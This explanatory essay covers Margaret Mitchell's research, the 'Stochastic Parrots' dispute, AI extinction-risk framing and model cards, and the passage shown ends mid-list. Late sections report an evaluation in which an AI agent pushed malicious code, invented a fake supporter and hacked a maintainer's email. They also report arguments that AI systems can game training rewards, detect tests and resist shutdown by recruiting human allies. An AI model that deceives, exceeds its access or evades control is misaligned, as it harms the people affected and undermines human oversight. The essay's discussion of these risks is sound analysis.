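# Margaret Mitchell on existential-risk framing and fully autonomous AI agents

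## Mitchell's career, the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the break with Google

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in machine learning and on documenting AI systems. She founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google dismissed her in February 2021, for reasons she and the company dispute. She is now a researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. She argues that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, and that measuring and documenting AI systems guards against both near-term and long-term dangers. She also argues that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

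Mitchell came to AI from linguistics. She earned a bachelor's degree at Reed College, a master's in computational linguistics at the University of Washington and a doctorate at the University of Aberdeen, with a thesis on how a program can produce phrases that pick out visible objects. From 2005 to 2012, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Margaret Mitchell* profile, she also worked at Oregon Health and Science University on language technology for people with neurological disorders and people who do not speak. She then held a postdoctoral post at Johns Hopkins and in 2013 joined Microsoft Research, where she worked on turning images into sentences. She also led the development of Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that describes the visual world to blind and low-vision users.

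### The explosion photographs and reporting bias

Image description improved quickly in those years because of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training on examples. These networks needed a lot of data and computing power. Mitchell recalls in her *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law* (2024) that she kept a secret cluster of eight graphics processors in a closet and fed her systems blog posts, social media conversations and online photo albums.

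In 2015 she gave one of these systems a series of Flickr photographs of the Buncefield fire, in which petrol leaking at an oil storage terminal caused an explosion that injured dozens of people. The system produced a comment on how great it was. Mitchell traces the output to the training data, which leaned towards positive sentiment. This is a single anecdote, told nine years later, but her explanation is plausible because people who post captions online are mostly sharing things they liked.

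Researchers had already measured a related bias, which they call reporting bias. People write down what is notable and leave out what is typical, so text gives a distorted picture of the world even when every sentence in it is true. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), which Mitchell co-wrote, gives the example of a yellow Vespa and a bunch of yellow bananas. People describe the Vespa as yellow but rarely mention the colour of the bananas. A program that learns "yellow" from captions therefore learns when people mention the colour rather than when it is present.

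To measure the effect, Misra and colleagues compared captions with complete object labels for 73 kinds of object in a standard set of photographs. The object with the worst reporting bias appeared in captions about half as often as in the pictures. They then split the classifier in two. One part estimates whether a thing is visible, and the other estimates whether a person would mention it, given that it is or is not visible. Together they predict the caption, and training requires only the captions. On 1,000 common caption words, the split raised average precision modestly, from 34.0 for a strong existing method to 36.3. On messy Flickr tags, it doubled the baseline's performance.

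More data of the same kind does not help, because new captions will also omit the colour of bananas. Mitchell says she concluded at Google, which she joined in 2016, that amassing more data tended to reproduce the same skews. This became a central argument of "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that preceded her dismissal.

### Training a model against its own bias

One way to handle skewed data is to change how the model learns from it. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) took this approach in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* to address a problem that deleting data cannot solve. Someone who wants income predictions that do not depend on sex could drop the sex column, but a model can recover much of it from occupation, marital status and hours worked.

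Their method trains two models together. The predictor takes a person's data and outputs an estimate, say the probability that the person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The adversary receives that output and has to guess the protected trait. If it can beat chance, the estimate is leaking information about sex. At each step, training adjusts the adversary to guess better. It then moves the predictor's weights against this direction:

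∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P is the predictor's error and L_A is the adversary's. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change in the predictor's weights that raises an error fastest, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. Moving the weights against ∇L_P makes the predictions more accurate. Subtracting the projection removes any part of that change that would also help the adversary. The term with α pushes the adversary's error up, and α sets how strongly.

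The kind of fairness achieved depends on what information the adversary receives. If it receives only the estimate, success means demographic parity, where the distribution of predictions is the same for women and men. If it also receives the person's true income bracket, success means equality of odds, where women and men in the same true bracket face the same error rates. Someone has to choose between the two goals because they generally conflict.

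A small synthetic test in the paper shows why ignoring a protected trait is not enough to remove bias. Ordinary training gave the trait a weight of +0.7, while adversarial training gave it −0.6, because the model had to use the trait to cancel its influence through a correlated variable.

The main experiment used census records and aimed at equality of odds.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
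|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners whom the model placed in the high bracket | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners whom the model missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps between the sexes are not statistically significant. But among high earners, almost all of the narrowing came from the model getting worse at recognising well-paid men. Of the 3,256 men who earned above the line, it found 2,062 before the treatment and 1,840 after. Of the 590 women, it found 325 before and 327 after. The result satisfies the definition, but it barely helped the well-paid women whom the old model had overlooked.

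Zhang and colleagues also acknowledged that the training is "often touchy" and that most neural networks do not meet the conditions their proofs require. Four years later, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) noted that earlier work had not applied the technique to large language models or dealt with gender that had not been labelled beforehand. The second omission was serious because text from the web does not come with gender labels.

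In 2014 Mitchell co-founded an annual workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, according to the GoldLab Foundation's profile *Margaret Mitchell, Ph.D*, and she later co-wrote research on detecting mental-health conditions from social media posts. In 2016 she told Bloomberg that AI had a "sea of dudes" problem. She helped organise a 2017 workshop on ethics in language processing and later gave a TED talk on building AI that helps people. Her 2019 paper with Ben Hutchinson showed that designers of educational tests had argued over many of the same definitions of fairness half a century earlier. Another 2019 paper, with Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Hutchinson, proposed perturbation tests, which swap one person's name for another's in a sentence and check whether a model's sentiment or toxicity score changes. In 2021 she co-wrote a paper on finding skewed associations in image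 labels when there are no correct answers to compare against.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

Meanwhile language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce it, were growing very fast. Google's BERT, dated 2019 in a table in the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, had 340 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 16 gigabytes of training text. By early 2021, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether people had thought enough about the risks of this growth. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru co-led the Ethical AI team with Mitchell.

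"Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy and money. It cites a study that put one training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure is at the high end because it includes an automated search over many model designs; training BERT once used roughly as much energy as one flight across America. The argument about who is harmed is stronger. People in the Maldives and in flood-stricken Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate, and nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

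Another worry is that people can mistake the size of the training data for diversity. Developers collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the range further. One dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual, which removed pornography but also some pages that LGBTQ people write for one another. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for when a dataset is undocumented and too big to document afterwards. They propose collecting only as much data as the documentation budget can cover. Taken literally, that rule would have prevented most of the large models of the time.

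Models pick up bias from such data, and "Stochastic Parrots" cites measurements by several independent teams to support this. BERT associated phrases about disability with more negative words. GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts, and GPT-2's training text included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites. Auditing catches only some of this, because an auditor has to know in advance which groups to check, and automated toxicity scorers rate text as more toxic just for mentioning marginalised groups.

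The paper became famous for Bender and colleagues' argument that a language model learns from the form of text alone, with no access to what the text is about. Readers supply the meaning, because people cannot help reading fluent sentences as somebody's attempt to communicate. The model stitches together word sequences according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" is a term from statistics, which *In defense of stochastic parrots* explains with poker, where any one deal is random but repeated deals settle into a known distribution. As an example of the danger of fluent machine output, "Stochastic Parrots" cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

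### The firing

Seven people wrote the paper, but only four names appear on it. According to its acknowledgements, an employer required some authors to remove their names. In the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson alongside the published four. Mitchell is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

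Gebru left Google in December 2020. She said the company had fired her, while Google insisted she had resigned. Close to 6,000 people, 2,700 of them Google employees, signed a letter supporting her, according to Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021). Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised to look into what had happened. In January 2021 Mitchell ran a script on her own corporate account to find and download emails that allegedly documented discriminatory treatment of Gebru, and an automated system locked her out.

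Google dismissed Mitchell after a five-week investigation, citing data security. It said she had taken thousands of files and shared them with several outside accounts. Mitchell had publicly criticized Google's record on diversity and what she saw as censorship of research, and she had used the script to search for evidence on Gebru's behalf. Tech Brew's interview *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021) attributes both her departure and Gebru's to disagreements over the paper, but notes that Google disputes this. In the interview, Mitchell describes the dismissal as another barrier in a career spent getting past them, and says it left her without salary or severance.

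Both accounts could be true. Copying files can be a real breach of policy, and a company already in conflict with an employee may be quick to punish such a breach. The pressure on the paper is easier to establish because the acknowledgements record it.

Mitchell worked as a consultant for some months and then joined Hugging Face, then a firm of about 60 people. Silicon Republic reported that she would start in October 2021 and work on tools to check training data for bias. She also took charge of data governance for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations building a language model with more attention to ethics. One of her aims for the following five years was a right of contestation, which would let people object to the use of their text in training. She told Tech Brew she worried that people would think she wanted to stop technology, when she wanted to slow it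 down and regulate it. She described herself as "very tech-positive".

### LaMDA and the quarrel over the metaphor

In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, Mitchell's co-author on the adversarial learning paper, said publicly that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient. The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch* attributes the claim to habit, since people are so used to fluent language coming from a thinking person that they assume a thinker behind it. Gebru and Mitchell responded in a Washington Post op-ed that they had warned Google about this outcome, in which people credit a program with a mind because its text reads well.

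Lemoine worked in the field and knew how such systems are built, so his case suggests that expertise is weak protection. It supports the 2021 paper's claim about readers, but the paper's separate claim that the machine lacks understanding has held up much less well.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates seven claims that people make when they call language models stochastic parrots. One is that a model is essentially a table of the odds that one word follows another. The essay calls this refuted, since today's networks build internal representations that no such table contains. Another is that models' apparent reasoning is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar problems, which gets harder to maintain as models do research mathematics at expert level. A third claim, which still stands, is that using language properly requires being answerable for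 what one says, and a model is not. But this claim is about social standing and leaves open what the model can do. The essay objects that critics who lose the argument over one claim can switch to another without saying so.

A commenter thinks the essay is unfair to the paper on the first point. Bender and colleagues knew that modern networks differ from word tables, and claimed only that language models do nothing except predict text from context. The commenter accepts this claim for models with no other training, but thinks it stopped being true once developers added post-training, which uses feedback and rewards to reshape a model's behaviour. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* turns the same point into a dilemma. "Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system trained on string prediction. Under that definition, the argument covers only a class of systems that stopped being state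 of the art years ago. If people apply it to current models, which also learn from images and from reinforcement (rewards for successful outputs), they go beyond its premises.

Mitchell gave her own answer in March 2026, in a Medium post titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". As *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes it, she distinguishes language models from "AI systems", the larger products built around them, and says that these systems are not stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as a guard against "anthropomorphic traps", in which human-sounding output leads people to believe that something human-like produced it. The essay accepts that the trap is real, but doubts that the phrase was originally meant as a guard against it and thinks that Mitchell still slips in the stronger claim that language models do not reason.

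She concedes a good deal with this distinction. It fits agents that search the web and run code, and even a sympathetic writer, in *On Flocks*, has stopped using the parrot metaphor for them. It does less to resolve the dilemma, because reinforcement learning changes the language model's own weights, not just the software around it. The warning about readers does not depend on the disputed premise, since someone can be wrong to see a person in a chatbot even if the chatbot reasons well.

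### Existential risk, longtermism and AGI

Mitchell's later disputes, including the one over a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training, center on terms from outside her field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, so a lasting global tyranny would qualify even if everyone survived it. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists reason that even a small reduction in extinction risk is very valuable because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. A person can also fear extinction without being a longtermist, purely for the sake of people already born. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, but there is no agreed test for it, and people who use the term often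 disagree about which tasks count.

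## The objection to framing AI risk as human extinction

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

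The signatories' main reason was that they thought labs were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or let machines flood the world with propaganda. The letter does not use the word "extinction". A one-sentence statement published two months later did, and it placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had signed the statement with more than 350 others.

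By 5 May the March letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A footnote to its first sentence listed twelve works as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. One was "Stochastic Parrots", which Mitchell co-wrote under a pseudonym.

### The reply from Mitchell and her co-authors

On 31 March the paper's four listed authors, Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, answered the letter through DAIR, Gebru's research institute. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* starts from the claim that harms from AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If so, the letter is wrong to locate the danger in a future machine instead of in companies operating now. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause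 on AI development* quotes the harms they meant: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulation to target transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with a number of the letter's proposals and had made some of them themselves in 2021. Their example was provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real media from synthetic. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered discussion towards "imagined 'powerful digital minds'". They also objected to the letter's call to give society time to adapt, because it treated the technology as inevitable. In their view, the race to build larger models was "a set of decisions driven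 by the profit motive", and people could decide differently.

The letter also called for auditing, new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI, so the two sides agreed on more than watermarking. But its main demand, a six-month pause, would have done little for anyone already harmed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that the pause did not cover systems already on the market. A company could have kept selling a biased product throughout the six months.

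The four also attacked longtermism, the outlook behind the letter. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quotes them calling it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems in use. They associated the institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. The worry is that if the interests of those trillions count, they will vastly outweigh those of an underpaid data worker today.

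This objection is serious for anyone who ranks problems purely by the number of future lives at stake, but weaker against the letter, which never appeals to that number. The signatories also included people known for different concerns, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims about AI. And a person's reasons for raising a danger have little bearing on whether it exists.

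### What Mitchell said on her own

Press coverage tended to treat several critics as one, but Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* attributes their remarks separately. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and that, by "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given", the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Bender, not Mitchell, called some of the claims "unhinged".

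Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, made the remark about "Hollywood-level attention". She did not work on "Stochastic Parrots", but the letter also cited her research. She had argued that present-day AI could already influence decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She accepted that AI could worsen existential risks, and denied only that it had to reach human-level intelligence first.

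Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing a paper meant only that its authors endorsed the sentence where it was cited. This doesn't really answer the complaint, because that sentence was about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and "Stochastic Parrots" had warned people against seeing understanding in language models at all.

Mitchell's claim about who benefits is harder to settle. According to Time's 2023 profile *Margaret Mitchell*, she believes that AI is less powerful than many people claim, and that talk of it ending the world perversely helps the companies promoting it. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, as PC Gamer noted, though Tegmark said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. A halt to training seems unlikely to have helped the leading companies. The claim fits the May statement better, since the heads of two such companies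 signed it and it committed them to nothing specific. In a separate interview, Mitchell told Time that what kept her up at night was "less about the technology itself and more about the culture that is creating it".

### The case against AGI as a goal

Mitchell, who complained that the letter was vague, makes a related but longer argument about AGI in a position paper she wrote with Dori-Hacohen and fourteen others. The paper was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic venue. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. Mitchell and her co-authors think researchers would face all six anyway, but that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

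| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Journalists and researchers repeat claims about AGI uncritically, although definitions conflict |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
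| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat political or ethical choices as technical ones | Proposals for "universal intelligence" do not examine which abilities are desirable, or for whom |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that lacks merit | Researchers chase top benchmark scores that poorly reflect performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions | Engineers struggle to test "standard operating conditions" for a system meant to act in any environment |
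| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Image recognition still mistook Black people for gorillas more than eight years after the first reports |

OpenAI's own definitions of AGI differ enough that a company could meet either one without meeting the other. Its public charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports of an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

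The paper recommends stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many of them at once, and spreading computing power more evenly across approaches. It also recommends giving users, data annotators, other disciplines and affected communities a say in choosing goals. An obvious reply is that the field could keep AGI as its goal and define it better, as Google DeepMind has tried to do with its "Levels of AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. But they expect the term to attract hype however carefully anyone defines it, and they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many.

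The argument is convincing as a criticism of careless language. The paper gives examples to support its claim that AGI talk makes science worse, but it does not measure the effect. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin acknowledged that every problem in the paper's section on bad science exists independently of AGI. The argument also does little to answer fears of extinction, because someone can describe a dangerous system by what it could do without using the term "AGI".

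Mitchell made the political argument more bluntly than the paper does. She told Hendrix that AGI has no very concrete meaning but functions "as a narrative for people to prioritize their own interests". As a counterexample, she cited her work on assistive technology, where the goal is to help people and generality has no value in itself. In June 2025 she told the Financial Times that AGI was "just like vibes, vibes and snake oil". Slashdot reproduced the remarks in *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*. Mitchell also warned of a "massive rift" between those who profit from AI and workers who lose income as their creative output goes into training data.

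### The case for taking extinction seriously

The letter's defenders did not accept that they had to choose between short-term and long-term risks. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both seriously. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which later released the May statement, said it was sensible to consider events that look unlikely but would be devastating. As with insurance, the worse an outcome is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public debate, criticizes the editors of *Nature* on these grounds for urging people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

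By November 2026, some of the most prominent people on this side no longer thought the outcome unlikely. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto (listed for 9 to 11 November in the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). He began by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and people who want to stop them are as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a takeover or soon after.

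His argument starts with training, which rewards an AI for getting a high score. Scoring well is different from wanting to help, and a capable system can learn to game the scoring. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton made the same point at the lectures, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Hinton compared human oversight of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

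Testing might catch the problem, but Christiano said systems can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano told the audience a system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. A government trying to shut it down might then look like the aggressor.

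A week later he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wanted labs to stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security was too weak to prevent theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a rival stole the methods, the labs could no longer slow down safely. He conceded that few people share this view.

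These percentages are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. But an argument based on them doesn't depend on longtermism, because a one-in-ten chance of losing control within a year would matter enormously to people already alive, including those Mitchell wants to protect.

They also complicate the suspicion that warnings of extinction are marketing. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and he was asking OpenAI, among others, to stop some of its most valuable work. But such warnings do not seem to deter investors. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, observed that new shareholders in the AI company Anthropic could not complain that its chief executive had failed to warn them, since he had talked of AI wiping out humanity. Mitchell may well be right that the warnings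 do a company little commercial harm, even when they are sincere.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that the real threats were wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, rather than AI's imagined power to destroy humanity. Critics often add that the imagined threat draws attention away from these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

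They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 3,000 in each of the first two studies and 4,800 in the third. All were in the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second. One group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

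The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the headlines had displaced other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
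| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value measures how easily chance could produce a difference that large, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only the drop in perceived impact in Study 2 points towards distraction, but it narrowly misses that threshold and did not recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

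This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a frightening story about the future makes people care less about bias or job losses. But survey respondents can rate both worries highly without having to choose between them. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so any crowding out would happen there, and the experiments did not study either. They also measured reactions to a few headlines in one sitting, while the public has had years of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, goes well beyond the data in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

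Evidence about institutions is thinner. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk reached discussions in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. This shows that the topic gained a place on the agenda, but not whether it displaced anything else. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the new attention probably had not taken resources from work on current harms. The forum's readers have a stake in that answer. Even if both kinds of work grew, work on present harms might have grown faster without the competition. Settling the question would require tracing budgets and legislative time before and after 2023 and comparing them with a plausible account of what would otherwise have happened.

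In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. On this evidence, even someone who fears extinction and wants public support for regulation might do better to emphasise nearer harms, as Mitchell does.

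### Were the capabilities imaginary?

In March 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI had "human-competitive intelligence". The letter cited a report by OpenAI and a paper on GPT-4 titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" to support its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. But the signatories were mainly worried about where the technology was heading, and they were closer to the truth about this than Mitchell and her co-authors. According to Constantin, Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month as one of his reasons for alarm in November 2026. He also cited a finding about Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

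Mitchell warns against inferring intelligence from fluent language, and she repeated the warning in her March 2026 essay *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. The warning is still sound, but the evidence for AI's abilities no longer depends on fluency. It now includes mathematical proofs, which are correct or incorrect however well they read.

A takeover would require a system that is capable and also acts against people's wishes. Christiano's main example of such behaviour was a UK AI Security Institute test from earlier in 2026. Field describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to the software site GitHub while pursuing a task. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent invented a supportive user to make the code look acceptable and hacked the maintainer's email. A single safety evaluation is weak evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary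 use, but much better evidence that the feared kind of behaviour is real. The effect on the maintainer did not depend on whether the agent has a mind.

The test also casts doubt on the 2023 statement's claim about where harm comes from. People gave the agent its task and are responsible for running the test, but according to Christiano, the agent came up with the deception itself. A regulator who looked only at the intentions of the company or the tester would miss this.

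Much of the critique does not depend on AI being weak. The complaint about taking creative work without consent is at least as strong if the resulting system can replace the people who made it. Concentrated power is a larger problem when AI is useful, and the public has more reason to demand transparency from a company whose systems can deceive people. Gebru has continued to make this kind of critique. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reports her accusing AI companies of "a ploy for regulatory capture" when existing laws could hold them liable. The phrase is Gebru's, but it resembles Mitchell's remarks about narratives that serve people in power.

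Christiano told an interviewer that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He fears a takeover that Mitchell's joint statement dismissed as imaginary, but he shares its view that people decide how fast AI develops.

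## Documentation, measurement and foresight as the alternative

Mitchell wants developers to write down what a system is for, test it separately on each group of people it will affect, and think about misuse before they build it. Governments would then require companies to show this work.

At Google, Mitchell found these habits hard to establish because promotions went to people who launched things. She told the Senate in 2024 that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". So she and her colleagues designed the model card, a piece of ethics work that an engineer could launch.

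### What a model card contains

A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses and limits and gives its test results by group and context. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* recommends one or two pages under nine headings and includes a completed card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

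| Heading | What it covers | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type | A neural network from Google and the University of Toronto, 2018 |
| Intended use | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Adding cartoon smiles or finding smiling photos, but not detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may change results | Age and gender tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
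| Metrics | Which errors to count | False positives, false negatives and two related rates |
| Evaluation data | What the developers tested on | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | What the model learned from | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and combination of groups | Reported smiles were wrong most often for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data and possible harms | The faces belong to public figures |
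| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | Gender labels were binary, and there were no labels for skin type |

The reason for testing combinations of groups comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so separate figures for sex and race hid the problem.

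### A worked example

If a program examines scans from 1,000 people with cancer and finds the cancer in 950 of them, its recall, the share of real cases it finds, is 95%. A disaggregated evaluation reports this figure separately for each group of patients.

| | People with cancer | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Group B | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |
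| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The program is more than seven times as likely to miss a cancer in Group B as in Group A. This difference doesn't show in the overall figure because Group A supplies nine tenths of the cases (0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%).

Recall is also harder to measure precisely in small groups. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Group B's recall runs from about 68% to 84%. Suppose the developers then split Group B by age and find that the program caught 65 of 70 cancers in younger people (93%) but only 12 of 30 in older people (40%). The split locates the problem more precisely, but the interval for older people is wider, from about 25% to 58%. Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals for this reason, and they acknowledge that test sets suited to such breakdowns were still uncommon.

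Recall alone is not enough either. A program that flagged every scan would score 100% in both groups, so a useful card would also report false alarms. In her Senate testimony, Mitchell asked legislators not to write "accuracy" into law, using cancer detection as an example. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that never detects it is 99% accurate.

### How developers fill in the cards

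Model cards have spread further than most ideas in AI ethics. Hugging Face adopted them as a convention, and large developers often publish a model card or a longer "system card" with a release. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which had two Hugging Face employees among its authors, found that 32,111 of the platform's 74,970 models, or 43%, had cards in October 2022. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million public models on the platform in February 2026.

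Developers often leave model cards incomplete. Liang and colleagues found that 74% of cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Even when a card had an evaluation section, it tended to give a single score for the whole test set, which Mitchell had designed the card to prevent.

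Later studies used different samples and methods, so their figures do not form a trend:

- *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, of which 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% gave information about bias.
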